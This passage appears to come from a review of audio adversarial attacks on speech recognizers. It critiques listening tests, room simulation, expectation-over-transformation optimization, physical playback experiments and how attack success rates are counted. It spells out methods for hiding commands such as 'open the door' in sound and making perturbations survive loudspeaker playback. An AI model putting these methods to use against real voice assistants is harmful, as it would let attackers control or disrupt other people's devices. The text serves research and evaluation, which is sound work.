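Vadillo and Santana sorted the clips by loudness, and each of the 18 participants heard clips of only one level. They first heard 12 clips, some clean and some perturbed, named the command in each, and rated from 1 to 5 how free the clip seemed of artificial noise. They then did six rounds of an ABX test. In each round, they heard a clean and a perturbed version of a clip, then one of the two again, and had to say which it was. Guessing gives 50% correct answers. If a listener hears the difference in a share h of the rounds and guesses in the others, the expected score is h + (1 − h)/2, which gives the last column below.

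| Speech level | ABX answers correct | 95% interval | Implied share of rounds in which listeners heard the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 97.2% | 85–99% | 94% |
| Medium | 91.7% | 78–98% | 83% |
| Loud | 55.6% | 38–72% | 11% |

The perturbations did not make the commands harder to understand. Of the 216 clips in the first part, listeners misidentified 13, and nine of those were clean. But listeners gave a rating of 4 or 5 to 33% of the perturbed clips, compared with 65.5% of the clean ones. When the speech was loud, though, perturbed clips received these high ratings slightly more often than clean clips.

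Thirty-six rounds are too few to support Vadillo and Santana's conclusion that listeners cannot distinguish the perturbations in loud speech. The data are consistent with a true score of 72%, which would mean that people heard the difference in 44% of rounds. The interval is also probably too narrow, because it was calculated as if the rounds were independent, although they came from only six people.

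The results for quiet and medium speech are much clearer. One reason is that Vadillo and Santana limited the norm of the perturbation itself, so the same perturbation was larger relative to quiet speech, and some quiet clips may have missed the −32 dB standard. The other reason is that a peak-level difference depends on the loudest moment of the speech, but people notice the perturbation in the gaps around the word. When Vadillo and Santana compared mean levels in those gaps, about half of the perturbations were above −20 dB.

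The web page of sound samples for the study *On the Human Evaluation of Audio Adversarial Examples* includes one perturbation that scores −30 dB on the usual measure and −13 dB on the one that Vadillo and Santana propose, and another that scores −32 dB and −7 dB. The second is 2 dB quieter than the first on the usual measure but 6 dB louder on the proposed one. A later version of the study with 36 listeners also found the usual metrics unreliable, according to the University of the Basque Country's *Seeking a way of preventing audio models for AI machine learning from being fooled* (2021).

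Masking thresholds seem to predict audibility better, but only with a safety margin. Listeners in earlier studies had heard masked attacks, so Schwarzer and colleagues lowered the thresholds by at least 12 dB for their listening test, which used perturbations computed for single recordings. Fifteen audio and multimedia researchers took an ABX test on 12 pairs of clips and answered correctly 59% of the time. After accounting for repeated answers from the same people about the same clips, the team could not rule out guessing, though scores varied widely between listeners and between clips. In simulated rooms, they had to reduce the margin to 6 dB for the attack to work, and a slight crackling became audible.

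How audible an attack seems can also depend on what listeners are asked. AudioShield is a universal perturbation that people can add to their own speech to stop software from transcribing it. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025), which introduced it, had 49 people rate the quality of single clips from 1 to 5 without hearing the originals. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) had 20 people compare each attacked clip with its original, and it describes AudioShield's perturbation as clearly audible and almost enough to prevent people from recognizing the words. The later study promotes a rival attack, so its description calls for some caution, but if it is right, AudioShield is close to jamming.

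### A masking penalty that helped the attack

Qin and colleagues note that allowing a larger amplitude makes an attack more reliable across simulated rooms but also easier to hear. In a physical over-the-air test, however, Protopopov (2026) found that quieter attacks worked better, as reported in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*.

Protopopov's program made Wav2Vec 2.0 output a chosen sentence and penalized any part of the perturbation that exceeded the masking threshold, with a weight, λ, setting the strength of the penalty. He played each finished attack ten times through a portable loudspeaker, recorded it with a laptop, and counted a success only when the transcript matched the chosen sentence exactly. He also measured the WER against the chosen sentence, so a lower WER means a more effective attack. When λ was raised from 0 to 0.15, the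 number of successful plays rose from zero to four and the WER fell from 44% to 9%.

The comparison mixes the effect of masking with the effect of more optimization. The program raised λ only when the current attack already worked in every simulated room, so the attack with the higher λ was also optimized for much longer (11.5 hours, compared with one hour for the other). A fairer test would also run the attack without the penalty for 11.5 hours. With only ten plays, four successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The pattern did recur in two of three further comparisons, in which Protopopov left out parts of the simulation. Success rose from 0% to 20% in one and from 0% to 10% in another. In the third, which had no simulated rooms, it stayed at 0%.

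Protopopov reports that the higher λ made the attacks less noticeable, but that they still sounded like noise. He ran no formal listening test. He had planned to raise λ to 1 but gave up because the computing time grew exponentially. The experiment does not show whether an attack on this model can be both inaudible and reliable over the air.

### Does it matter if people can hear the attack?

Some defences are based on the assumption that an audible attack is much less of a threat. *Dompteur* (2021), for example, describes a recognizer designed to force attackers to use sounds that people can hear, and its listening tests indicate that the design works. Audibility protects a user only if somebody is present, notices the sound, finds it suspicious, and intervenes before the system acts on it.

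People can hear a sound without suspecting anything. *PhantomSound* (2023) separates listeners who hear a sound but take it for normal noise from those who find it strange and those who understand it. Its 20 volunteers pretended to talk to a voice assistant while attack sounds played. The sounds were meaningless fragments of speech, but some volunteers thought they understood them. In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018), 25 people listened to each of six attacks, knowing that there was a hidden voice, and chose among eight phrases. For five of the attacks, only one or two people picked the right phrase, fewer than the roughly three expected from guessing. This shows that people didn't understand those attacks, but they could still have noticed a strange noise, so the phrase test alone doesn't establish the study's conclusion that the attacks are almost unnoticeable.

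Liu and colleagues tested their disguised segments on 20 people, who believed that all the clips were recordings of everyday sounds. On a five-point scale for naturalness, real sounds scored 4.1 and the segments scored between 2.4 and 2.9, depending on the recognizer under attack. People found the segments with the highest SNR, 25.1 dB, the least natural. SNR here compares each segment with the notification or horn it imitates, so a high value should mean a good imitation. The reversed order could be chance, because there were only three recognizers and the ratings varied widely, but SNR clearly didn't predict how natural a segment would sound.

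Liu and colleagues argue that the segments could still blend into everyday settings. That is plausible, since their listeners judged each sound through headphones in a quiet room, whereas someone in a car or an office has other things to focus on. The researchers didn't test whether anyone would suspect an attack.

Music disguises a perturbation even better, because people have no reason to object to it. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes adversarial music that 20 listeners rated above white noise of equal energy. The listeners heard the music they were rating, so the paper is wrong to present their high ratings as evidence that the music is imperceptible.

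Audible attacks matter in many ordinary situations. A one-second sound is over before anybody can react, and nobody is listening when software transcribes a batch of recordings overnight. A loud noise that runs throughout a meeting is less of a threat, because somebody will probably look for the source. Audibility limits where and for how long an attacker can operate, and a defender should take that into account. But a test that uses only perturbations below the masking threshold doesn't show how robust a voice assistant is in a room with the radio on.

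### Changes with no small additive size

Many harmless changes to a recording produce a large difference between the altered and original samples, although every measure so far assumes this difference is small. Turning the volume up by 1 dB, which few people would notice, multiplies every sample by 1.12, so δ = 0.12x and the SNR is about 18 dB. Reversing the sign of every sample gives δ = −2x and an SNR of −6 dB, yet the recording sounds the same to most people.

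Attackers can use such changes. *Beyond Lₚ clipping* (2021) presents attacks based on equalization, which adjusts different frequency bands. It compares them with an older additive attack through a listening test in which 100 people judged which of two clips was noisier. The test included identical pairs to catch careless answers. The feature-vocoder attack of Liao and colleagues goes further and resynthesizes the whole waveform, so its samples may not match the original's even where the two sound alike.

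As evidence that little has changed, Liao and colleagues report a correlation of 0.9733 between the mel spectrograms of one original recording and its attacked version. This correlation can't easily replace a perturbation budget, because a consonant that turns one word into another may occupy only a small part of the spectrogram and barely affect the result. They also use DNSMOS, a network that predicts how people would rate speech quality, but a clear recording of a different sentence could score just as well. *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022) also shows that small perturbations can fool quality predictors of this kind.

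A more direct check is to have people transcribe the altered recordings. If they write down the original words and the recognizer doesn't, the recognizer has made a mistake, however large the change to the waveform. If people also write down different words, the attack has changed the speech itself, and the recognizer's transcript may be correct.

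## From the audio file to the microphone

Most of the attacks described so far were given to the recognizer as audio files. To affect a voice assistant in a room, the sound has to travel from a loudspeaker through the air to a microphone, and each stage changes it. Researchers can play the attack and record the result, which is slow, or simulate the changes, which is fast but only as accurate as the model of the room. The two methods have given very different results, sometimes for the same attack.

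### The channel as an equation

Suppose a person speaks while a hidden loudspeaker plays a universal perturbation. The recognizer receives

y = m(r ∗ x + h ∗ l(δ) + w).

Here l is the effect of the loudspeaker, r is the path through the room from the person's mouth to the microphone, h is the path from the loudspeaker to the microphone, w is background noise, and m is the effect of the microphone and the device's processing. If one loudspeaker plays a mixture of the speech x and the perturbation δ, both take the same path, and y = m(h ∗ l(x + δ) + w).

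The path h is a room impulse response, which is the recording the room would give of a single click. It starts with a spike for the direct sound, followed by weaker spikes for the echoes. Since any sound amounts to a series of clicks of different heights, the recording of that sound is a sum of delayed and scaled copies of h. The symbol ∗ stands for this sum, called convolution. For the i-th sample, it is

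(h ∗ δ)ᵢ = h₀δᵢ + h₁δᵢ₋₁ + h₂δᵢ₋₂ + …

and it continues for as long as the room rings. Acousticians describe the ringing by the reverberation time, T₆₀, in which the sound fades by 60 dB. With a T₆₀ of half a second and 16,000 samples per second, each recorded sample mixes about 8,000 samples of the original.

A single echo can change the balance of frequencies in a perturbation. If the echo travels 17 cm further than the direct sound, it arrives half a millisecond late. That is half a cycle of a 1,000 Hz tone, so the echo partly cancels the direct sound, and an echo half as strong as the direct sound halves the tone's amplitude. For a 2,000 Hz tone the delay is a full cycle, and the same echo raises the amplitude by half. Moving the microphone a few centimetres changes which frequencies are strengthened and which are weakened, so a perturbation that depends on an exact balance between frequencies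 can fail.

A loudspeaker removes some frequencies and distorts others when it plays loudly. Protopopov modelled the loudspeaker and the microphone with a filter that passes only 50 to 8,000 Hz, which accounts for the missing frequencies but not the distortion.

Noise matters because many perturbations are hardly louder than the background noise in a room. *AudiDoS* (Gong, Ramos and colleagues, 2019) reports that normal speech is about 30 dB above the ambient noise in a quiet room. The perturbation that spoiled 89.1% of transcripts for DeepSpeech peaked 32 dB below the speech, so after playback it would be about as loud as the noise. If the perturbation plays from a separate loudspeaker, moving that loudspeaker from 1 m to 10 cm away from the microphone makes its direct sound about 20 dB stronger, and a limit on the size of δ in the file does not prevent this.

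Finally, phones and smart speakers often adjust the volume automatically, suppress steady noise and compress the audio. Noise suppression may be a particular problem for a universal perturbation that plays in a loop, because the device can treat it as noise from a fan or an engine. None of the simulations described below includes this kind of processing.

### When the speech starts

A sound meant for live speech must not only survive the channel but also work regardless of when the person starts speaking and how the recognizer's analysis windows line up with the sound. Protopopov addressed the window alignment by adding a random length of silence to both ends of the audio at every optimization step.

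Gong and colleagues dealt with the unknown starting time by playing a short perturbation in a loop. The person then starts speaking at a random point in the loop, which has the same effect as moving a piece of the perturbation from its end to its beginning. They therefore rotated the perturbation in this way at random during training. Their main target was a small network that recognizes 35 spoken words in one-second clips, and they tested the perturbation at ten rotations, 100 milliseconds apart. With a peak 33 dB below the speech, it caused errors on 75.3% of clips when aligned as in training and on 63.2% on average across the rotations. Random noise with the same peak caused errors on 24.2% of clips, and the network made errors on 3.4% of clean clips. Misalignment therefore lowered the attack's error rate by about 12 percentage points, but the attack still caused far more errors than noise.

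A shorter loop leaves less room for misalignment. Gong and colleagues used a loop of only 20 milliseconds against DeepSpeech2, a full recognizer. The word error rate (WER) was 99.4% with alignment and 97.8% without. But random noise with the same peak raised this model's WER from 23.6% to 85.9%, so most of the increase didn't require an adversarial sound.

### Expectation over transformation

The attacker doesn't know the channel in advance but can guess what kinds of channel are likely. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, turned this idea into a general method, expectation over transformation, for images that have to fool a classifier from many angles and in different light. For a universal perturbation with a chosen transcript y*, the objective is to find the δ within the budget B that minimizes

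E[ loss(f(t(x, δ)), y*) ], for x drawn from D and t drawn from T.

T is the attacker's distribution of channels, and t(x, δ) is the recording that channel t would produce. For an untargeted attack, the attacker instead maximizes the loss for the correct transcript. Nobody can compute the average exactly, so the program estimates it again at every step:

1. Draw an utterance and a handful of channels, each with its own impulse response, noise and time shift.
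2. Compute the recording that each channel would produce with the current δ.
3. Run the recognizer on all the recordings and average the losses.
4. Compute the derivative of this average with respect to every sample of δ, and change δ slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. Shrink δ if it exceeds the budget, then return to step 1 with a new utterance and new channels.

The fourth step works because convolution has a simple derivative. If one sample of δ changes by a small amount, the recorded sample k places later changes by hₖ times that amount. The program can therefore trace the error back through the simulated room as easily as through a layer of the network.

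Athalye and colleagues printed a three-dimensional turtle that an image classifier labelled as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. They note that nobody can model the physical world exactly, but they found that the result of optimizing over an approximate distribution carried over to it. They also found that a broader distribution generally requires a larger perturbation. An audio attack designed to work in more rooms will therefore generally have to be louder, but one designed for only a few may fail elsewhere. Because the objective is an average, its value can be very good even if the attack always fails in some rooms.

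### Early attacks in real rooms

Yakura and Sakuma applied the method to speech recognition in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*. They hid three short phrases, such as "open the door", in two four-second clips of music and attacked DeepSpeech. They restricted the perturbation to 1,000–4,000 Hz, drew from 615 impulse responses measured in real rooms, and added white noise. They played the altered clips in a meeting room, with the loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone, and also broadcast them to a portable radio. For each of the six combinations of clip and phrase, they found a version that produced the exact phrase in ten out of ten plays through both the loudspeaker and the radio, at SNRs between 0.2 and 13.4 dB.

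These perfect scores are uncertain, because ten successes in ten plays are compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%. Yakura and Sakuma also played 500 intermediate versions from each optimization ten times each, and reported the one with the highest SNR among those that never failed. They used the same plays to choose a version and to measure its success, which favours lucky versions. Testing the chosen version with new plays would have removed this bias. The attacks were also not universal, since each perturbation was computed for one piece of music and played together with it through the loudspeaker.

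The more lasting result is a comparison of the three channel effects for the phrase "hello world". Without noise in the simulation, no version worked over the air. Without the impulse responses, which model echoes, the attack worked only at SNRs of about −4 dB, compared with 9.3 and 11.8 dB for the full method. Including them let the attackers make the perturbation about five or six times smaller.

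In *IMPERIO*, Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020) objected that Yakura and Sakuma's procedure needed access to the room. Their attack used only simulated rooms. They described each box-shaped room by ten numbers: its three dimensions, the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone, and the reverberation time. They switched to a new random room after every ten optimization steps. They attacked Kaldi, a recognizer in which a network estimates the probabilities of speech sounds and a separate search finds the words. The attacks were again targeted and computed for single recordings.

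They made 20 attacks for each setting, discarded those too loud to store in an audio file, and played the others five times each in a laboratory with adjustable acoustics. As in Protopopov's test, WER is measured against the attacker's phrase, so a lower WER means a stronger attack. The two versions in the table differ in how many samples of each impulse response the simulation used.

| Reverberation time | WER, 512 samples | Exact phrase | WER, 8,192 samples | Exact phrase |
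|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 s | 42.2% | 5 of 20 | 33.3% | 2 of 20 |
| 0.51 s | 68.9% | 1 of 20 | 42.0% | 2 of 20 |
| 0.65 s | 91.6% | 0 of 20 | 68.7% | 2 of 20 |

More echo weakened both versions, and simulating longer echoes made the attack more robust. Part of that gain may come from loudness, because optimizing with long impulse responses also made the perturbation about 4 dB louder. Schönherr and colleagues tested the attack with long responses in three ordinary rooms. The WER was 40.0% in a lecture room, 55.3% in a meeting room and 74.0% in an office, with one or two exact successes in each. One attack also worked with the loudspeaker outside the office and the door open.

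They also tried to tailor the attack to the laboratory by narrowing the ranges of room size and reverberation time, and report that the generic attack clearly did better. Its WER was lower, at 42.2% against 65.0% for attacks hidden in speech, but both versions had six exact successes in 60 across speech, music and birdsong. The tailoring was also imperfect, because the simulated ceilings were between 3 and 5 metres high and the real one was about 2.8 metres.

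### 86% in simulation, none in the office

The widest gap between simulation and playback comes from Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*. They attacked a SpeechBrain recognizer with 50 recordings from audiobooks and four target sentences, from "Please open the door" to "Their assumed character changed with their changing opportunities". They compared four attacks:

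- a baseline that limits only the norm of the perturbation;
- a robust attack that adds expectation over transformation;
- a psychoacoustic attack that penalizes sound above the masking threshold instead of limiting the norm;
- a combined attack with both the masking penalty and expectation over transformation.

For the robust and combined attacks, the program added noise at every step, made eight copies of the audio, and applied the impulse response of a different simulated room to each copy. A neural network generated these impulse responses on demand from the room's dimensions, its sound absorption, and the positions of the loudspeaker and listener. The program also shifted each copy by a random amount so that the attack wouldn't depend on one alignment of the analysis windows.

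For the simulated test, they passed each attack through ten random transformations. For the physical test, they played each one ten times in a small, fairly quiet office, with the loudspeaker 50 cm from the microphone. The table gives averages over the four target sentences. A lower WER again means a stronger attack. The last column comes from a listening test on the audio files.

| Attack | SNR | WER in simulation | WER in the office | Clips that listeners rated clean |
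|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 22.7 dB | 100% | 98.96% | 14% |
| Robust | 15.6 dB | 36.5% | 94.80% | 2% |
| Psychoacoustic | 7.1 dB | 100% | 99.95% | 36% |
| Combined | 3.6 dB | 26.4% | 97.40% | 6% |

One table in the paper lists 94.80% for the psychoacoustic attack and 99.95% for the robust one. This appears to be an error, since the text and a second table both list 94.80% for the robust attack.

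Simulated and office results differed most for the easiest target sentence, "Please open the door." Among the recordings for which the robust attack found a solution, the recognizer transcribed the target exactly in 86.16% of simulated trials, but in none of roughly 490 plays in the office. The attack still had some effect there, because single words from the target often appeared in the transcripts. The baseline and psychoacoustic attacks had no such effect. Their WER fell slightly below 100% only because some original sentences happened to share words with the targets. The robust attack's WER rose to 97.6% at two metres and 99.0% at three metres.

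Ettenhofer and colleagues then asked whether their simulated rooms resembled the office. They didn't know the office's reverberation time, so they trained new attacks on different ranges and played them all. Training on 0.4 to 0.8 seconds gave a WER of 95.0%, and 0.2 to 0.5 seconds gave 81.4%. The best range, 0.4 to 0.5 seconds, gave 74.8% and produced the exact phrase in 8.4% of plays. Two of the 50 recordings succeeded every time and accounted for nearly half of all successes, so the 8.4% reflects a few attacks that work in this office more than many that work occasionally.

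The attack also worked better with more simulated room impulse responses. When the program used a fixed pool of 32 instead of new ones at every step, the attack produced the exact phrase in 14% to 18% of simulated trials. With a pool of 128, it did so in 46% to 48%. The program had evidently adapted the perturbation to the particular responses in the pool. It made almost no difference whether the responses came from many rooms or from many positions in one room, which suggests that the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone matter more than the walls.

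In the listening test, 25 colleagues and friends heard the clips through their own headphones or loudspeakers. They rated 82% of the original recordings as clean, far more than for any attack. They ranked the psychoacoustic attack best of the four for quality, with an average rank of 1.18, and the robust attack worst, with 3.68, even though the robust attack's SNR was more than 8 dB higher. Listeners always transcribed the original sentence correctly, and only one recognized any part of a hidden phrase, the word "please". Preparing the attack for rooms had therefore made it much more noticeable, and it still didn't work in the one room where the team tried it.

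### Universal perturbations in simulated and real rooms

A universal perturbation passes through the same channel, but the attacker must design it without knowing the room or the speech. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Real-Time, Universal, and Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Speaker Recognition Systems*, looked for a single sound that would make a system mistake any of 109 speakers for a chosen one. They optimized one second of sound and repeated it to match the length of each utterance. Delivered as audio files, with a peak 19 dB below the speech, these perturbations succeeded 99.95% of the time.

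They then computed impulse responses for 120 random placements of the loudspeaker and microphone in one simulated room, 5 metres square and 3 metres high. They trained on 100 of the placements and tested on the other 20, with an average success rate of 90.19%. Perturbations trained without impulse responses succeeded in 1.33% of the simulated trials, hardly more than the 0.9% expected from a random choice among 109 people. Including the room in training therefore restores nearly all of the attack's success.

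But no audio was played through a loudspeaker, and the simulation made the attack easier than it would be in a real room. The test placements were in the same room as the training placements, and the perturbation always began together with the utterance. The speech and the perturbation passed through the same impulse response, as if one loudspeaker had played both, although the attack that Xie, Shi and colleagues describe uses a hidden loudspeaker near a person who is speaking. The simulation also added no noise. Their quietest perturbation, at −34 dB, still succeeded 78.25% of the time, but they compare its level to the ambient noise in a quiet room, so in a real quiet room it would have been mixed with noise at about the same level.

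Gong and colleagues, by contrast, simulated random starting times but no rooms, and then played the perturbation in an office. A phone next to the microphone repeated the one-second perturbation, while a second phone or a portable loudspeaker, 30 cm away, played 100 spoken words. The speech and the perturbation took different paths to the microphone and were not synchronized, as in a real attack. They also played the words alone and with random noise. The table shows the share of words that the network got wrong, with the peak of each added sound limited to 0.01.

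| | Clean words | With random noise | With the perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| As files | 3% | 22% | 75% |
| Words played by a phone | 37% | 37% | 68% |
| Words played by a portable loudspeaker | 20% | 36% | 72% |

The clean column gives a 37% error rate for ordinary playback through the phone, so the perturbation didn't cause every error. At the limit of 0.01, the error rate was 31 to 36 percentage points higher with the perturbation than with random noise. When Gong and colleagues doubled the limit, it was 26 to 30 points higher. With only 100 words per condition, each of these four differences is uncertain by about 13 points, but all of them show more errors with the perturbation. Gong and colleagues don't give the playback levels at the microphone, so the limit describes the perturbation only in the file.

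This perturbation's survival is surprising, because the speaker-recognition attack collapsed without room training. One likely reason is that any wrong word counted as a success, whereas Xie, Shi and colleagues needed the system to identify one particular person out of 109. The attacking phone was also close to the microphone, which probably helped. At that distance the direct sound is much stronger than the echoes, so h ∗ δ is similar to a louder or quieter δ. The result may not hold for a loudspeaker across the room.

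AudioShield, the privacy tool from *Whispering Under the Eaves*, converts the user's speech into the internal code of a speech synthesizer, adds a fixed universal perturbation to that code rather than to the sound, and generates new audio from the result. A loudspeaker therefore can't add the perturbation to speech that is already in the air. For use in rooms, its developers trained AudioShield with 615 measured impulse responses. They played ten of its output clips from a laptop to phones running Google Assistant, Alexa and Siri, at distances of 10, 20 and 50 cm. AudioShield succeeded in 62 of the 90 combinations of clip, assistant and distance, or 69%. At 50 cm, it succeeded on eight of ten clips with Siri, five with Google Assistant and three with Alexa.

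The developers played each clip three times and kept the best result for AudioShield. If the three plays were independent, a success rate of 32% per play would give 69% for the best of three. The plays were probably not independent, so the rate for a single play should lie between 32% and 69%. The comparison also has no results for clean speech, and a transcript with half its characters wrong counted as a success whatever the cause. The developers noticed that the success of two older attacks sometimes rose with distance, which they attribute to background noise that garbled more of the words.

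A second experiment tests less of the channel, although it sounds more realistic. A Bluetooth loudspeaker played clean speech to a laptop 50 cm away, and AudioShield altered the recording before commercial services transcribed it. AudioShield succeeded in 35 of 40 trials, but its perturbation was never played through the loudspeaker. This set-up suits the tool's main purpose, protecting calls from automated eavesdropping, but the result is not evidence that the perturbation survives playback.

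More recent experiments have paid closer attention to the playback setup. Liao and colleagues played clean speech through the same equipment as their attack and measured a word error rate of 7.45% for the clean speech and 78.23% for the attack. *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (2026) describes a test in which separate loudspeakers on opposite sides of the microphone played the speech and the attack sound.

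### Did the room stop the attack, or did the simulation fail?

An attack may succeed in simulation but fail in a room because the room protects the system or because the simulation did not match the room. Ettenhofer and colleagues' office test best separates these explanations, because the office and the recognizer stayed the same while the simulation changed. Exact success rose from zero to 8.4% when the team adjusted a single range in the simulation, so the simulation was partly responsible for the earlier failure. The team suspects that it also lacked other effects, especially those of the loudspeaker and microphone. Protopopov's small experiment gives this some support. With his full simulation, which included over 700 rooms, the attack succeeded in four of ten plays. Leaving out the device filter halved that number, and leaving out the time shifts reduced it to one.

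Schönherr and colleagues' tailored attack had a worse WER than the generic attack, which seems to point the other way. But matching one room more closely also reduces variety in training, and Ettenhofer and colleagues' results with pools of 32 and 128 impulse responses show how much that can hurt. Their successful adjustment narrowed only the reverberation time and left the room sizes and positions random. The two results may therefore be compatible, although the recognizers and rooms differed too much to be sure.

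The room itself offers some protection. More echo and greater distance generally weakened the attacks, and preparing them for many rooms made them louder. In Ettenhofer and colleagues' experiment, this preparation lowered the SNR by 7 dB and cut the share of recordings for which the program found any solution from 94.5% to 71.5%. An attacker with a strict limit on loudness might find no attack that works in a room with enough echo, even with a perfect simulation.

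Defenders can't rely on that protection, though, because it comes from the room rather than the recognizer and disappears if the attacker puts a phone next to the microphone. It also matters less against an attacker who can prepare many attacks and use the best one, as Schönherr and colleagues recommend. GhostPrefix, the 2026 universal attack, succeeded in about 90% of physical trials after training with room effects, so playback is not a general barrier.

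Testers could find out which explanation applies by measuring the impulse response of the room they use, as Schönherr and colleagues did and Ettenhofer and colleagues did not. They could then subtract the recording that the simulation predicts from the one the microphone made, and compare the remainder with h ∗ δ, the perturbation as it should have arrived. If the remainder is larger than h ∗ δ, the simulation is too coarse for a failed attack to count as evidence of robustness. If it is much smaller and the attack still fails, the attacker had a fair chance in that room, and the failure is informative about that attack.

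## What an over-the-air success rate measures

An attack success rate is the number of successful trials divided by the total number of trials. Testers decide what counts as a success, which trials to include, and where to play the sound. Any of these decisions can change the rate by tens of percentage points, even when the attack and the recognizer stay the same.

### The quantity behind the rate

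A rate from a few hundred plays is mainly useful as an estimate of how often the attack would work in other plays. As before, f is the recognizer, D the distribution of utterances, T the distribution of channels, and t(x, δ) the recording that channel t produces. Let s be the success rule, which gives 1 if the transcript meets the attacker's goal and 0 if it doesn't. The rate then estimates

α = P[ s(f(t(x, δ))) = 1 ], for x drawn from D and t drawn from T.

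*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for comparing two such rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and each must estimate its own quantity accurately. The paper is about jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a language model break its safety rules, but its reasoning also applies to audio.

One published comparison fails the first condition. It reports a success rate of 89% for one jailbreak method and 31% for another, but the first method had 392 attempts at each request and needed only one to work, while the second had a single attempt. A method that succeeds in 1% of attempts has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of succeeding at least once in 392.

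An over-the-air success rate can depend on how many times each attack is played. Schönherr and colleagues played each attack five times and counted it as a success if the recognizer transcribed it exactly, apparently in at least one play. By that count, an attack that works in 10% of plays would succeed 41% of the time. This measure is reasonable for an attacker who can repeat a command in an empty house. Someone trying to disrupt live speech gets only one chance at each sentence, so the single-play rate is the relevant measure for that attack.

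### What counts as a success

The strictest common rule for a targeted attack is that the transcript must match the attacker's phrase exactly. Protopopov's best attack met this rule in four of ten plays, although its average WER against the target was only 9%. Under a looser rule that required a WER below 50%, the same recordings would have had a success rate of at least 90%, because at most one of ten plays averaging 9% can have a WER of 50% or more. His attack without the masking penalty never produced the exact phrase, but its average WER of 44% means at least two of its ten plays would have passed the looser rule.

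Schönherr and colleagues argue that only an exact match counts in a real attack. That is right for a system that needs a fixed command, but an assistant that interprets free speech might well open the door on hearing "please open door", so the exact-match rate understates the danger for that kind of system.

Untargeted attacks need a threshold for how wrong a transcript must be, and the loosest counts any error. *aaeCAPTCHA* (2022) uses this threshold for audio puzzles meant to keep automated programs out of websites. It suits that task because a program that has to type the exact answer fails if it gets one word wrong. Sun and colleagues require at least half the characters to be wrong, and they call the share of transcripts that meet this rule the success rate of attack. *aaeCAPTCHA* uses the same term for the share of perturbed puzzles that the recognizer transcribes *correctly*, because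 the attacker there is the program solving the puzzle. A higher rate in that paper therefore means a less effective perturbation.

### Which trials are in the denominator

*Concept-Based Adversarial Audio*, from November 2026, shows how much a success rate can depend on its denominator. It attacks systems that recognize everyday sounds, such as gunshots and barking, and does not test speech recognition. The attack generates a new recording instead of adding a perturbation to an existing one. For example, it might generate a different meow that the system classifies as a gunshot. The attacker can't query the target system and works only with CLAP models, which are public networks that match sounds with text descriptions. Each attack generates ten candidates, discards those that two independent networks no longer recognize as a meow, and keeps the one that best fools the public models. The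 target system isn't used to choose the candidate, so the success rate is not a best-of-ten rate.

In the study, the success rate of an attack that only needs a wrong answer is the percentage of answers, correct without the attack, that it makes wrong. On one collection of 50 kinds of sound, supplied as files, the new attack had a success rate of 69.2% against Audio Flamingo 2, an audio-language model, compared with 18.3% for a conventional small perturbation. These rates have different denominators because the model correctly classified 49.3% of the original recordings, which the small perturbation altered, but only 18.0% of the sounds generated without the adversarial step, which are the baseline for the new attack. The new attack therefore turned correct answers into wrong ones for about 12.5% of all sounds, and the small perturbation did so for about 9.0%.

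Counting only the sounds the model would otherwise get right is sensible, because the attack doesn't cause errors the model would have made anyway. But the 69.2% therefore covers fewer than one in five of the generated sounds. For attacks that need a chosen answer, the same study counts every sound.

Papers also commonly calculate the success rate using only the recordings for which the attack worked digitally. Ettenhofer and colleagues did this in their simulated tests, where their robust attack found a solution for only 48% of recordings with the hardest target sentence. Leaving out the rest helps measure the channel's effect, since an attack that fails as a file can't show whether a room would have stopped it. But an attacker who needs one particular recording to work must succeed both digitally and over the air, so the chance of success is the product of the two rates.

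### Clean speech needs to take the same path

Playing speech through a loudspeaker causes recognition errors even without an attack. Liao and colleagues included a control for these errors when they published their feature-vocoder attack in June 2026. The attack changes the internal description of an utterance by at most a tenth of its norm, and a vocoder (a network that generates audio) then resynthesizes the speech. The attack isn't universal because it has to be computed separately for each utterance, which takes about ten seconds.

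The physical test used smartphone re-recordings of 100 English utterances from three speakers, each in a clean and an attacked version. The word error rate was 7.45% for clean speech and 78.23% for attacked speech, so the equipment and the recognizer's ordinary mistakes explain only a small part of the errors on attacked speech.

The error rates for clean playback are needed to interpret the office test by Gong and colleagues. Under attack, the error rates were similar, at 68% with the phone and 72% with the portable loudspeaker, but without the attack they were 37% and 20%. If every word that failed without the attack also failed under it, then of every 100 words played through the phone, the perturbation caused errors in 31 of the 63 that would otherwise have been recognized, or 49%. With the loudspeaker, the share was 65%.

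A control without the attack matters most when any transcription error counts as a success. At the word error rate that Liao and colleagues measured for clean playback, a ten-word sentence would contain at least one error about 54% of the time if word errors were independent. An attack that did nothing would then appear to succeed in more than half of trials. The control matters much less when success requires an exact command, which Ziv and colleagues never got from random noise.

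Clean playback doesn't control for every difference, however. In Liao and colleagues' test, only the attacked speech had passed through the vocoder. A test on files suggests that this had little effect. When the researchers removed the part of the objective that rewards transcription errors, the resynthesized speech had a WER of 6.6%, compared with 4.75% for the original recordings. Ten volunteers transcribed the attacked audio with a WER of 5.47%, so the speech was still intelligible. The most complete control would be to add a random change of the same size as the attack's to the speech, pass it through the vocoder and play it over the loudspeaker.

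The 78.23% is also an average WER, not a success rate. It could mean that the recognizer got 78% of the words wrong in every utterance, or that it got every word wrong in 78 of every 100 utterances and none wrong in the rest. If an attack counts as successful when at least half the words are wrong, the success rate would be 100% in the first case and 78% in the second.

### Three samples of the physical world

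Liao and colleagues tested their attack in one indoor setting, with the phone facing the loudspeaker and the volume fixed. They don't state the distance, the volume or which recognizer they used. If they used the small Whisper model, on which they computed the attack, the attacker had full knowledge of the target. They fairly describe the experiment as an initial validation.

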